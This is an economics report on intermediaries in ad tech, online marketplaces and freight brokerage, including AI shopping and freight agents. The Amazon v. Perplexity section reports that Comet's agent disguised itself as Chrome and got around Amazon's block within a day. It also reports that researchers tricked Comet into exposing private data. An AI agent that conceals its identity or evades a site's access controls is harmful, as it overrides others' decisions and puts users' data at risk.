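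The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. It found that DFP favoured AdX, for example by sending it the value of the best competing bid, and that Google's buying tools mostly avoided other exchanges. It therefore held Google responsible for its conduct as a buyer's agent too, whereas the American court had rejected the claim about advertisers' networks. The Commission gave Google 60 days to propose a way to end the conflict of interest, and said its preliminary view was that only selling part of the business would end it. In November Google instead offered changes to its products, including more freedom for publishers to set different minimum prices for different bidders. It also said it would appeal against the fine.

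### What an intermediary can do with the bids

Google's advantages came from controlling which bids reached whom and in what order. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies that power in a general model with one seller, several bidders and an intermediary that decides which bids the seller receives. One motivation for the paper was platforms through which AI agents may soon do much of their buying.

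In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a seller runs one with a minimum price of $1, and one bidder would pay $8 and another $6. If both bids reach the seller, it gets $6. But the intermediary can hold back the lower bid, leaving the seller with a single bidder and only its $1 minimum.

The intermediary makes money from this by auctioning the right to decide what the seller sees. That right is worth $7 to one bidder and $5 to the other, since whoever has it can buy the item for $1. The first bidder wins it and pays $5.

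| | Bids go straight to the seller | Intermediary controls the bids |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays in total | $6 | $6 |
| Seller receives | $6 | $1 |
| Intermediary receives | $0 | $5 |

The winner pays the same as before, so it has no reason to complain. The seller has lost $5, but sees only an auction that attracted little interest.

Suppose the seller raises its minimum to $4 whenever only one bid arrives. The broker can then send an invented $1 bid along with the real one. The seller sees two bidders, applies its ordinary rules and again receives $1. Liu and colleagues prove that any fixed set of auction rules fails in this way. Whoever controls the bids will find the combination that gets the item for the lowest price, so the seller might as well name that price instead of holding an auction.

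Naming a price helps, but the intermediary then adds its own charge. Suppose a single buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $8. A seller dealing directly with the buyer would ask $4, sell half the time and earn $2 on average. With an intermediary, the seller's best price is still $4, but the intermediary adds $2, so the buyer faces a price of $6 and accepts only a quarter of the time. The seller now earns $1 on average and the intermediary earns 50 cents. The remaining 50 cents of the original $2 is lost because some worthwhile deals no longer happen.

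The seller can do much worse if a few buyers would pay very large sums. For example, if the chance of a buyer accepting a price of p dollars is 1/(1 + p), half would pay $1 and one in a hundred would pay $99. If the seller asks for $1 and the intermediary adds $98, only one buyer in a hundred accepts, so the intermediary earns 98 cents per buyer on average and the seller earns one cent. Liu and colleagues show that the seller's share can become arbitrarily small in such cases, but that the seller keeps a fixed fraction of its original revenue when very high valuations are rarer.

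These results assume that the seller commits to its rules first and the intermediary responds. If the intermediary commits first, it can be the one left with almost nothing. When neither knows the other's rules in advance, both may end up worse off than under either order. A seller that wants protection therefore needs to know what the intermediary charges, which PwC's auditors had trouble finding out.

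Something similar to the withheld bid may have happened. Texas and other states allege in a separate lawsuit that Google ran a secret program named Bernanke from 2013. Google Ads normally sent its two highest bids to AdX, where the second could set the price. According to the states, the program sometimes dropped the second bid, so the publisher received less while the advertiser paid as before. Google allegedly used the difference to raise its customers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost. Google denies wrongdoing. Even if the states are right, some publishers would have gained from the higher bids, so the overall loss is hard to calculate.

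In the model, every bidder has to go through the same intermediary, which makes it harsher than most real markets. Publishers weakened Google's position when they used header bidding to get live bids from other exchanges, and Google's later rules mattered because they limited what publishers could do with that information. An AI assistant that handled all of a person's shopping would be closer to the monopolist in the model. A shop that received one low offer through the assistant would not know whether it had other interested customers, unless some of them could also reach the shop directly.

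## Online marketplaces and the dispute over outside shopping agents

Amazon and eBay both started in 1995 by cutting out older middlemen. A book normally went from the publisher to a wholesaler and then to a shop. Amazon took orders on a website, so it needed no shops, and it relied less on wholesalers as it built its own warehouses. eBay let people sell each other things they would otherwise have taken to an antique dealer or advertised in a newspaper. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, which gave strangers a reputation to protect and partly replaced the assurances a dealer used to give.

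In 2000 Amazon began letting other businesses sell on the same pages as its own goods. Independent sellers accounted for 3% of the value of goods sold on Amazon in 1999 and 58% in 2018, according to Jeff Bezos's 2018 letter to shareholders. A kettle maker no longer needs a distributor and a chain of shops to reach the public, but would struggle without Amazon.

### What a seller pays Amazon

Most sellers pay Amazon in three ways. The referral fee is a percentage of each sale, 15% in most categories. Fulfilment fees pay for storing, packing and delivering the goods. Sellers also bid for advertising places among the search results and pay when a shopper clicks.

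The research firm Marketplace Pulse, which sampled sellers' accounts, estimated that Amazon's referral, fulfilment and advertising charges together took about 35% of a typical seller's revenue in 2016 and 52% in 2022. The referral fee hardly changed, so the increase came from fulfilment and advertising. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against Amazon's market power, put the average at 19% in 2014, 35% in 2020 and 45% in 2023. Its figures are lower partly because they include sellers who deliver their own goods. Amazon has since slowed the increases, keeping its main US fees unchanged in 2025 and raising them by an average of eight cents an item in 2026. Those fees don't include advertising, whose price depends on sellers' bids.

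The table splits the charges on a $30 kettle, using shares within the ranges that Marketplace Pulse found.

| Charge | Share of price | On a $30 kettle | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral fee | 15% | $4.50 | Access to customers, plus card processing |
| Fulfilment | 25% | $7.50 | Storage and delivery |
| Advertising | 10% | $3.00 | A better place in the results |
| Total | 50% | $15.00 | |

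The seller would have to pay for storage and delivery wherever it sold the kettle, and card processing might cost $1. That leaves about $6.50, or 22% of the price, as payment for access to Amazon's customers. Part of the fulfilment fee also pays for access, because a seller that uses Amazon's warehouses qualifies for Prime delivery and has a better chance of getting the main "buy" button. By comparison, eBay, which has no warehouses, charges a little over 13% in most categories, including card processing, and sells advertising on top.

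Advertising is the charge that cheaper software is least likely to reduce. Suppose five sellers offer almost identical kettles and each makes $5 on a sale before advertising. Each would pay up to $5 per sale for the top position, so bidding transfers much of the profit to Amazon. If AI saves each seller $1 in office costs, each can bid up to $6.

### How eBay's layout changed its sellers' prices

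A marketplace also influences prices through the order in which it shows offers. *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce* (Dinerstein, Einav, Levin and Sundaresan, 2018) studies a change to eBay's search pages. Before 2011, someone who searched for a particular video game got a list ordered by eBay's estimate of relevance, which gave little weight to a low price. The list might mix new copies, used copies and accessories. After the redesign, a shopper could pick the exact product and then see its offers with the cheapest near the top.

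Prices fell by roughly 5% to 15% for many products. The goods were the same, and shoppers had always been able to look through every listing, but a seller that cut its price now moved up the page and gained more customers than before. Under the textbook rule for profit margins, a layout that raises a seller's elasticity of demand from 5 to 10 cuts its margin from 20% to 10%. Dinerstein and colleagues also used browsing data to estimate a model of how people searched, and the model reproduced most of the effect.

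The same design was less suitable for goods that differ in ways the price doesn't reflect. eBay later ran a randomised experiment that showed how much harder such goods are to rank, because the cheapest offer may be a poor one.

A marketplace that earns money from advertising only partly benefits from strict price competition, because sellers with thin margins have little left to bid for ads. It can also use its layout to make up for lost fees. Ma (2026), in *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, simulated a platform under regulated commissions and found that it could sustain its revenue by changing which buyers and sellers it matched. These changes did not always harm the market, since in the simulations they could also support smaller sellers after an economic shock. An AI agent that reads and sorts every listing itself would take much of this power away from the platform.

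### Whose agent does the shopping

A platform-provided agent is one that a marketplace supplies for use on its own service, such as Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. A customer uses a user-controlled agent on several platforms, none of which operates it. Examples include Meta's Muse and the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity.

| | Platform-provided agent | User-controlled agent |
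|---|---|---|
| Who sees the shopper's requests | The marketplace | The AI company, across many shops |
| What the marketplace learns | Requests, comparisons and purchases | Pages opened and purchases |
| Who can steer the shopper | The marketplace | The AI company |
| Who might pay for it | Sellers, through fees and advertising | The user, advertisers, or sellers through a commission |

The term "user-controlled" slightly overstates the user's control, because the user chooses the agent but a company still runs it. That company could take money from sellers for recommending their products, and even without such payments the agent may be biased. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents to evaluate other agents. For instance, a shopper could ask a second agent to check the first one's choice, but this is difficult if a marketplace admits only its own agent.

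### Amazon v. Perplexity

Kaba (2025), a lawyer acting for Amazon, gave the company's account of how the dispute began in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. Kaba wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which made returns awkward because the customers had not bought the goods directly from Amazon. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

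In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's assistant logging in to customers' own accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to PPC Land's account of the complaint. Amazon sued in early November.

Amazon objected that the agent concealed itself and gave customers worse service, since it might, for example, miss the best price or the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Kaba also cited security researchers who had tricked Comet into exposing private data. Insurance Journal (2025) reported Perplexity's reply that customers had the right to choose their own assistant and that their passwords stayed on their own devices. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting an advertising business worth $56.2 billion a year, according to a story republished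 by MEXC.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The security risk exists whatever Amazon's motives are, and early customers found that Comet sometimes bought the wrong thing (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But an agent doesn't look at advertisements the way a person does, and Amazon had its own plans for the technology. Its Buy For Me service orders goods from other companies' websites. In January 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon said they could opt out.

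On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon accounts and destroy the data they had collected. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and California computer crime laws, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold about a week later and overturned it on August 4.

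The federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity was the one accessing its computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, described the steps that the court considered:

1. The user asks the assistant to find an item, and the browser on the user's computer opens Amazon's page.
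2. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on what to click.
4. The browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

Perplexity's servers gave directions but, on this description, never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for ordinary customers to use an agent. Amazon had relied on Facebook's earlier court win against Power Ventures, which kept collecting data from users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges thought this and other older cases were imperfect guides to AI agents.

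The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that if users are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts.

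Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling depended on a particular description of which computer does what.

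### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, on the evening of September 20 without a court order, after Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. People who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the store's rules. By then Muse had overtaken ChatGPT to become the top app in Apple's App Store, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

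Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use a password without seeing it. Amazon also compared outside agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, because a delivery app can damage a restaurant's reputation by listing it without permission. But a restaurant that refuses the app loses only its own sales, while Amazon is refusing on behalf of all the independent sellers on its site, some of whom might welcome the agent's customers.

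The August ruling may not help Meta much. Muse keeps working while the app is closed, which suggests that some of it runs on Meta's computers. A court could then decide that Meta, rather than the user, was accessing the store.

### Agents that shops allow in

Other retailers have let AI companies sell for them, though the terms have changed quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and planned to extend it to merchants using Shopify, whose software runs many online shops. The seller charged the customer, delivered the goods and paid OpenAI a fee on the sale. The Information reported in January 2026 that the fee for Shopify merchants would be 4%, well below Amazon's 15%.

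Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon backed away from the service and by March had a new version built around finding and comparing products. The 4% fee ended with the old checkout. Charging sellers a low fee had not been enough to change how people shopped. A Walmart executive told Wired that people were about three times as likely to complete a purchase when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's own site as when they paid inside the chat.

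OpenAI's next attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, arrived on November 13, 2026 for American subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. The agent prepares an order, and the customer checks the items and total before approving them with a fingerprint or face scan. American Express, Mastercard or Visa then issues a token, a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The shop keeps control of prices, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). OpenAI takes no cut at first, according to a CNBC report cited in Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). The shop still pays its usual card fees, roughly 2% to 3% in the United States.

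OpenAI may start charging after the free introduction, since new marketplaces usually charge little until enough buyers and sellers depend on them. It also wants customers to delegate more of the purchase over time, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. For now, customers must approve every order, which limits both the mistakes an agent can make and the time it can save.

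Several companies have published technical standards for such sales. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe wrote one that lets an agent place an order through a shop's existing checkout system. Google's standard creates a signed record of what the customer authorised, which would help settle disputes about whether the customer wanted what the agent bought. Visa's lets an agent prove its identity to a website, which addresses Amazon's complaint about disguised agents but also makes agents easier to block. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites to check that they aren't blocking agents by accident, but OpenAI can do little about websites that block them deliberately.

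### Can Amazon keep its take rate by blocking agents?

The seller of the $30 kettle pays $6.50 for access to Amazon's customers, leaving $23.50 to cover delivery, card processing, the kettle itself and profit. If delivery costs the same elsewhere and an AI company charges 4%, the seller could offer the kettle on its own website for $24.48 and make the same profit.

Suppose shoppers would pay $2 extra for Amazon's familiar returns and saved addresses. If their agents compared both sites, Amazon could sell the kettle for at most $26.48. Its access charge would have to fall from $6.50 to $2.98, or from 22% of the price to about 11%. Amazon would still collect its $7.50 for fulfilment, because an agent can't deliver the kettle.

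Blocking the agent prevents this only for people who start shopping on Amazon. They see the $30 kettle and may never learn about the $24.48 one. Someone who asks Muse first sees the $24.48 kettle and no offer from Amazon, so Amazon loses the sale. The block therefore protects Amazon's take rate as long as most shoppers come to Amazon first, but the lost sales become expensive if that habit changes.

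Amazon has another defence, which would work even if it let agents in. The Federal Trade Commission alleges in a pending lawsuit that Amazon makes sellers harder to find if they charge less elsewhere, which would work much like a parity clause. A seller that feared this would charge $30 on its own website too, and the agent would find nothing cheaper. Amazon says it simply declines to promote badly priced offers.

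If Amazon let in agents that ignored advertisements, sellers would have no reason to make the $3 advertising payment, but Amazon could collect the same $3 by raising its referral fee from 15% to 25%. That increase would be much more visible than a rise in advertising bids, and sellers who don't advertise now would object. Amazon might also pay selected agents for sending customers, or charge them for entry. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he plans to partner with outside agents, according to AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*, so the current block may partly be a way to get better terms.

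Few marketplaces are in as strong a position. eBay changed its user agreement in early 2026 to ban shopping agents it had not approved, but a shopper whose agent can't use eBay has many other places to look. A small marketplace that blocks agents on its own mostly removes itself from their results. If the largest marketplaces all block them, agents become much less useful, and shoppers have more reason to keep starting their searches where they always have.

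## Freight brokerage: AI agents in use today

The United States has nearly 28,000 freight brokers, and a shipper who dislikes one broker's quote can call another within minutes. No broker can keep competitors out the way Amazon can. The large brokers already use AI agents for much of their daily work, and some publish financial accounts that show where part of the money goes.

### The gap between two prices

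A broker often agrees on a price with a shipper for up to a year (the contract rate), then finds a truck for each load at that day's price (the spot rate). C.H. Robinson buys most of its truckload transport at spot rates even when its customer has a contract, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). If a shipper pays $2,000 a load under contract and a truck costs $1,750, the broker keeps $250. If the truck's price rises to $1,900, the broker keeps $100 until it can renegotiate the contract.

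Brokers therefore tend to do well when spot rates fall, and they can also do well in a boom, when shippers who are short of trucks will pay very high rates. Craig Fuller, who runs a trade publication, argued in FreightWaves' *The Perfect Storm* that brokers were facing the worst combination, weak demand with rising spot rates. A federal crackdown was removing carriers whose drivers worked illegal hours, so the remaining trucks cost more, but shippers had no reason to accept higher contract rates. Fuller expected many brokers to fail in 2026, including large ones. Some had borrowed eight to ten times their earnings on terms that required a minimum margin.

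FreightWaves' *How are Freight Brokers Staying Afloat?* models a broker with about 20 staff and $30 million in annual revenue, using market figures from December 2025.

| For one load | Amount |
|---|---|
| The shipper pays | $1,912.00 |
| The carrier receives | $1,722.50 |
| The broker's margin | $189.50 |
| Payroll | $150.00 |
| Software, insurance and other overheads | $55.00 |
| Interest, because carriers want their money before shippers pay | $3.70 |
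| Loss | $19.20 |

The model comes from an executive at the publication's data business, which sells to brokers, and it describes a hypothetical typical firm. Still, it shows how thin brokers' margins can be. This broker keeps 9.9% of what the shipper pays but would need to keep about 11% to break even.

The same article estimates that highly automated brokers spend 40% to 50% less on dealing with carriers. If that work makes up half of the payroll, automation saves about $34 a load, and the loss of $19 becomes a profit of about $15. But every competitor with the same software could break even on a margin of $175, and some would bid for loads at close to that margin.

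This is likely because it is easy to become a freight broker. A new broker needs a licence, a bond, a phone and a subscription to a load board, which is a website where brokers advertise loads to truckers. By rough industry counts, the number of brokers grew from under 20,000 before the pandemic to around 30,000 in the freight boom of 2021 and 2022. It has fallen since then, but by much less than one might expect after several bad years.

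### C.H. Robinson's agents

An employee at C.H. Robinson used to take 20 minutes to answer a customer's request for a price. An AI agent now does it in 31 seconds, at any hour (Kahn, 2026, *Logistics company C.H. Robinson achieved a 45% productivity gain with AI agents*). Other agents process orders and schedule pickups and deliveries. The chief executive, Dave Bozeman, reports that productivity per employee has risen 45% since 2022. He says the faster quotes also bring in business, because customers now ask for more of them.

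C.H. Robinson also sends live prices into 44 planning systems made by other firms, which it tells investors "eliminates the need for our customers to shop around". Airlines hoped for something similar when they moved passengers from travel agents to their own websites. A shipper with its own AI agent could instead collect quotes from thirty brokers for every load.

Bozeman told Kahn that C.H. Robinson spends less than $2 million on tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. That is about five cents for each of its 37 million shipments a year, compared with the $52 a shipment it spent on running the company in 2025. The bill is low partly because the company builds almost all of its agents itself, using its own or open-source models.

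The engineers cost far more than the tokens. C.H. Robinson employs about 450 engineers for this work. If each costs $150,000 a year, the team costs $67.5 million, or $1.80 a shipment. The 20-person broker in the FreightWaves example would have to pay about $4,300 a load for the same team. In the earlier fixed-cost model, C.H. Robinson can build its own system, while small brokers have to rent one. Bozeman calls the system "a deep, wide moat" and says a competitor would need 15 to 20 different suppliers to copy it. He has an interest in saying so, and his claim also implies that most of the pieces are already for sale.

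Bozeman says AI isn't about replacing workers. Between 11% and 14% of employees leave in a normal year, and the company has not had to replace them. It has moved some of the people who used to prepare quotes into other jobs, such as advising customers on tariffs. But it has also dismissed people. Quartr's *C. H. Robinson (CHRW) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists $9.7 million in charges for workforce reductions in that quarter. Employee turnover in 2025 was 19%, of which only 11 percentage points were voluntary, though some of the other departures may have been employees who went with a European trucking business that the company sold in February.

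C.H. Robinson's headcount fell from about 17,400 at the end of 2022 to 11,855 at the end of 2025. It kept falling over the following months as AI agents took over pricing and tracking, according to Reuters' *C.H. Robinson to buy RXO for US$5.8B* (2026).

### Who got the savings

AI agents cannot account for all of the 45%. They did little of the work in the first nine months of 2023, yet shipments per person per day rose by 18% in that period, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson has weak quarter as expected, but productivity rises*. If the two measures are comparable, nearly half of the improvement came in those nine months. Bozeman, who joined in 2023, brought in methods from Toyota's factories for finding and removing unnecessary steps. The company was also cutting jobs in a freight slump, and shipments per person rise whenever staffing falls faster than shipments.

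The slump affected profits more than anything the company did with software. Gross profit here is what remains after paying for transport.

| C.H. Robinson | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on all transport | $3.48 billion | $2.49 billion | $2.59 billion |
| Gross profit on truckloads | $1.56 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Operating profit | $1.27 billion | $0.51 billion | $0.80 billion |
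| Employees at the end of the year | 17,400 | 15,200 | 11,900 |

C.H. Robinson's operating profit fell by about $750 million in one year when the pandemic boom ended, then recovered by about $280 million in two years. Gross profit on transport rose by only $100 million during the recovery, so most of the recovery came from lower costs, and it went to shareholders. If competition had forced the company to pass the savings on, gross profit should have fallen along with costs. Truckload gross profit instead stayed a little above $1 billion, though it depends on the number of loads as well as the margin on each.

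C.H. Robinson reported that operating expenses fell by 12.6%, or about $70 million, in the third quarter of 2025, but most of that drop had nothing to do with AI. The previous year's expenses had included a loss of about $57 million on the planned sale of its European business. Staff costs fell by only $12 million, which the company attributed to both the sale and productivity. Average headcount fell by 10.8%, but staff costs before severance fell by only about 5%, so the average cost per employee rose.

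A year later, freight was more expensive. C.H. Robinson's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 29.5% to $5.36 billion, according to StockStory's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) reports upbeat Q3 2026* (2026), and operating profit stayed at about 5% of revenue. Net profit rose 22%, from $163 million in the same quarter a year before (AP's *C.H. Robinson*, 2025) to $198.5 million (dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income*, 2026).

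Higher truck prices probably explain much of the extra revenue. *Brokers Winning Nervously* (Lindic and Jaroslawski, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 80% of brokers said spot rates had risen in the first half of the year. Demand was not the cause, since a widely used index of freight shipments was 4.8% lower in July than a year earlier. Shippers were paying more, and most of the increase went to carriers. If AI agents were also lowering the cost of arranging a load, shippers could hardly have noticed a saving of $34 when the truck cost a few hundred dollars more.

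Customers got faster quotes and round-the-clock service, which have some value even at the same price. But the clearest gains so far have gone to C.H. Robinson's shareholders, whose shares rose from $95.95 at the end of June 2025 to about $152 at the beginning of October 2026.

### Convoy, and software for rent

Convoy had tried to automate freight brokerage much earlier. Two former Amazon employees founded it in Seattle in 2015, and its app let a trucker accept a load without speaking to anyone. The software could also combine several loads into one trip, so the truck drove fewer miles empty. Investors including Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates valued the company at $3.8 billion in April 2022, but it stopped taking loads in October 2023.

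Convoy's managers blamed the freight slump and investors' reluctance to put in more money, but other brokers survived both. Convoy had hired expensive engineers before it had enough loads to pay for them, and shippers had little reason to pay more for a truck that a computer had found. Shippers could also leave easily. They only needed to send the same email to another broker, while travel customers who changed booking sites had to get used to a new website. FreightWaves reported that C.H. Robinson's finance chief, asked about October, said business trends had stayed much the same even after Convoy's collapse.

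After Convoy shut down, the freight company Flexport bought its software for a reported $16 million. In 2025, Flexport sold it for a reported $250 million to DAT, which runs one of the largest load boards and wanted to offer the software as a service to other brokers. Small brokers can now use technology that Convoy spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing for its exclusive use.

Start-ups such as HappyRobot, FleetWorks and Augment rent out AI agents for other parts of the job, including answering the phone. When a trucker calls about a load on the board, the agent asks for the carrier's federal registration number and looks it up. It then describes the load, offers a price and haggles, up to a limit the broker has set. If they agree, the agent books the load or passes the call to an employee. A broker that could answer only ten calls at once can now answer a hundred, which matters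 most in the minutes after it posts an attractive load.

Renting AI agents should help small brokers keep up on cost, but it won't give them the shipment records that C.H. Robinson uses to predict what a truck will cost on a given route. A broker that predicts badly either loses the shipper by quoting too much or loses money by quoting too little. Small brokers also have less money to lend. C.H. Robinson will advance a carrier up to 60% of its pay at pickup, and an owner with one truck who needs to buy fuel may care more about that than about how quickly a broker answers the phone.

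Bozeman wants to use the agents to win back small and medium-sized customers, among whom the company has lost market share in recent years. He told Kahn that human salespeople would do this with the help of AI assistants. These customers have been an important source of business for small brokers, who may therefore face a stronger competitor even though the software is cheap for them too.

### The share price fall of February 2026

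On February 12, 2026, C.H. Robinson's shares fell about 15%, and shares of RXO, another large broker, fell about 20%. The apparent cause was a press release from Algorhythm Holdings, a Florida company worth a few million dollars that used to sell karaoke machines. The company said customers of its SemiCab software were increasing their freight volumes by 300% to 400% without hiring more staff.

Until then, investors had treated AI as good news for C.H. Robinson. Its share price doubled between early 2024 and autumn 2025, partly because the company kept raising its estimate of how much AI would save, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast*. The press release, from a former karaoke business, raised the possibility that any competitor could get the same savings by renting the technology, which would make C.H. Robinson's cost advantage worth much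 less.

The announcement was a seller's description of its own product, and the size of the reaction is hard to justify from that alone. At the time, investors were selling shares in one industry after another that AI might disrupt. Citrini Research's fictional memo about the collapse of intermediaries came out ten days after the announcement.

Brokers' income did not collapse in the months that followed, and 63% of brokers reported higher revenue in the Truckstop and Bloomberg Intelligence survey for the first half of 2026. Yet 83% expected other brokers to go out of business, and they were more likely to blame poor management than low rates. These results don't settle the argument, because rising freight prices lift a broker's revenue whether or not its business is sound. A better test will come when truck prices fall again, since a broker with low costs could then cut its prices to take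 customers from brokers that still pay $150 a load in wages.

### The agreement to buy RXO

On October 5, 2026, C.H. Robinson agreed to buy RXO for $5.8 billion in cash and shares. The deal would combine two of the largest brokers that own few trucks, according to *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation* (Fisher, 2026). RXO had bought Coyote Logistics, a large competitor, for about $1 billion in 2024, but it lost money that year and the next, so size alone had not made it profitable.

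C.H. Robinson expects to save $300 million a year within two years of completing its purchase of RXO, according to Reuters. It already has the engineers and the AI agents, and running the agents on RXO's loads should cost a few cents per load. Hadfield and Koh described this kind of economy of scale.

RXO's shares rose 23% in early trading, while C.H. Robinson's fell 10%, reducing that company's value by about $1.8 billion. The offer was worth 29% more than RXO's last share price, a premium of at most $1.3 billion. C.H. Robinson's shareholders therefore lost more than the whole premium, as if they expected the savings to be worth nothing or the merger to do some damage. Early trading is a noisy guide, and investors may also have disliked the borrowing or the new shares.

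RXO's shareholders would receive $17.25 and 0.0856 of a C.H. Robinson share for each RXO share. After C.H. Robinson's shares fell 10%, this was worth about $28.95, 23% more than RXO's previous price. RXO's shares rose by almost exactly that much, leaving hardly any of the discount to the offer that usually appears when traders think regulators may block a merger.

US antitrust authorities must review a purchase of this size, but by their usual measures they have little reason to object. C.H. Robinson's North American trucking division had revenue of roughly $11.6 billion in 2025, and RXO's truck brokerage is a little over a third as large. If all American brokers handle about $100 billion of freight a year, a rough industry estimate, the two have about 12% and 4% of the market. The merger would add about 96 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, which would probably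 still be only a few hundred. Under their 2023 guidelines, the authorities presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and either brings the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market.

A national average could hide problems for particular customers. A retailer that needs thousands of trucks a week across the country can't use a broker with 20 employees, so it may have only a few brokers to choose from. The merged company might also use its size to push down truckers' pay, since brokers buy transport as well as sell it. Even so, carriers would run out of brokers to call only after many more acquisitions like this one.

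### False identities and small bonds

Freight brokerage attracts criminals because most deals are between strangers. In double brokering, an impostor poses as a carrier and accepts a load from a broker for, for example, $1,700, then poses as a broker and offers it to a real trucker for $1,900. The higher price attracts a truck quickly, and the impostor does not intend to pay it. After the trucker delivers the goods, the impostor collects the $1,700 and disappears, and the trucker asks the original broker or the shipper for the money. Sometimes the impostor has stolen a genuine carrier's name and registration number, and sometimes the goods disappear as well.

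Lindic and Jaroslawski report that FLS Transportation, a broker in Georgia, catches someone trying to steal a load about once a day. Its most recent loss was $650,000 worth of tools. CargoNet, which collects reports of cargo theft, estimated losses in the United States and Canada at about $725 million in 2025, about 60% more than the year before.

AI agents can help both brokers and fraudsters. A broker's agent can check whether a caller's phone number matches the carrier's registration, or whether a company that owned two trucks last month is now accepting loads in nine states. But a fraudster can use the same kind of software to call hundreds of brokers in a convincing voice. When agents handle both ends of the call, the two sides can no longer rely on noticing that something about the person sounds wrong.

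The bond that protects carriers when a broker doesn't pay them rose from $10,000 to $75,000 in 2013 under a 2012 federal law. Within months, the number of licensed brokers fell by more than a third. Since January 2026, the federal regulator has been able to suspend a broker whose available bond falls below $75,000 if the broker doesn't top it up within a week.

The bond is still small compared with what a broker owes. The $30 million broker in the FreightWaves example pays carriers about $27 million a year, 30 days after delivery, so it owes them about $2.2 million at any time. If it failed, the $75,000 bond would cover a little over 3% of that. The bond is the same for every broker, so if an AI agent let the same 20 people arrange five times as many loads, the debt would rise to about $11 million but the bond would not increase.

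### Unsafe carriers after Montgomery

In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* that Montgomery could pursue his claim that the broker C.H. Robinson had carelessly hired an unsafe carrier. A 1994 law stops states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and brokers. C.H. Robinson argued that a lawsuit over its choice of carrier was a form of state regulation, and the lower courts agreed. But the law leaves states their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles", and appeals courts had disagreed for years about whether that exception covered a broker, which neither owns nor drives the truck. The justices decided that the exception covers claims for carelessly hiring an unsafe carrier.

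Brokers felt the effects through their insurance. Thom Albrecht of the insurance firm Reliance Partners described "total chaos" for brokers renewing in May or early June, according to Lindic and Jaroslawski. The market had calmed by July 23, when a jury found against C.H. Robinson in another case. Two insurers then stopped covering freight brokers. A broker with $30 million to $40 million in revenue that used to pay about $10,000 a year for coverage above $5 million could now pay $30,000 to $40,000.

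For the broker in the FreightWaves example, the increase is less than $2 a load, which is small compared with what automation might save. But some firms need far more cover. One cut its insurance from $20 million to $15 million, then had to buy $40 million to $50 million after the July verdict.

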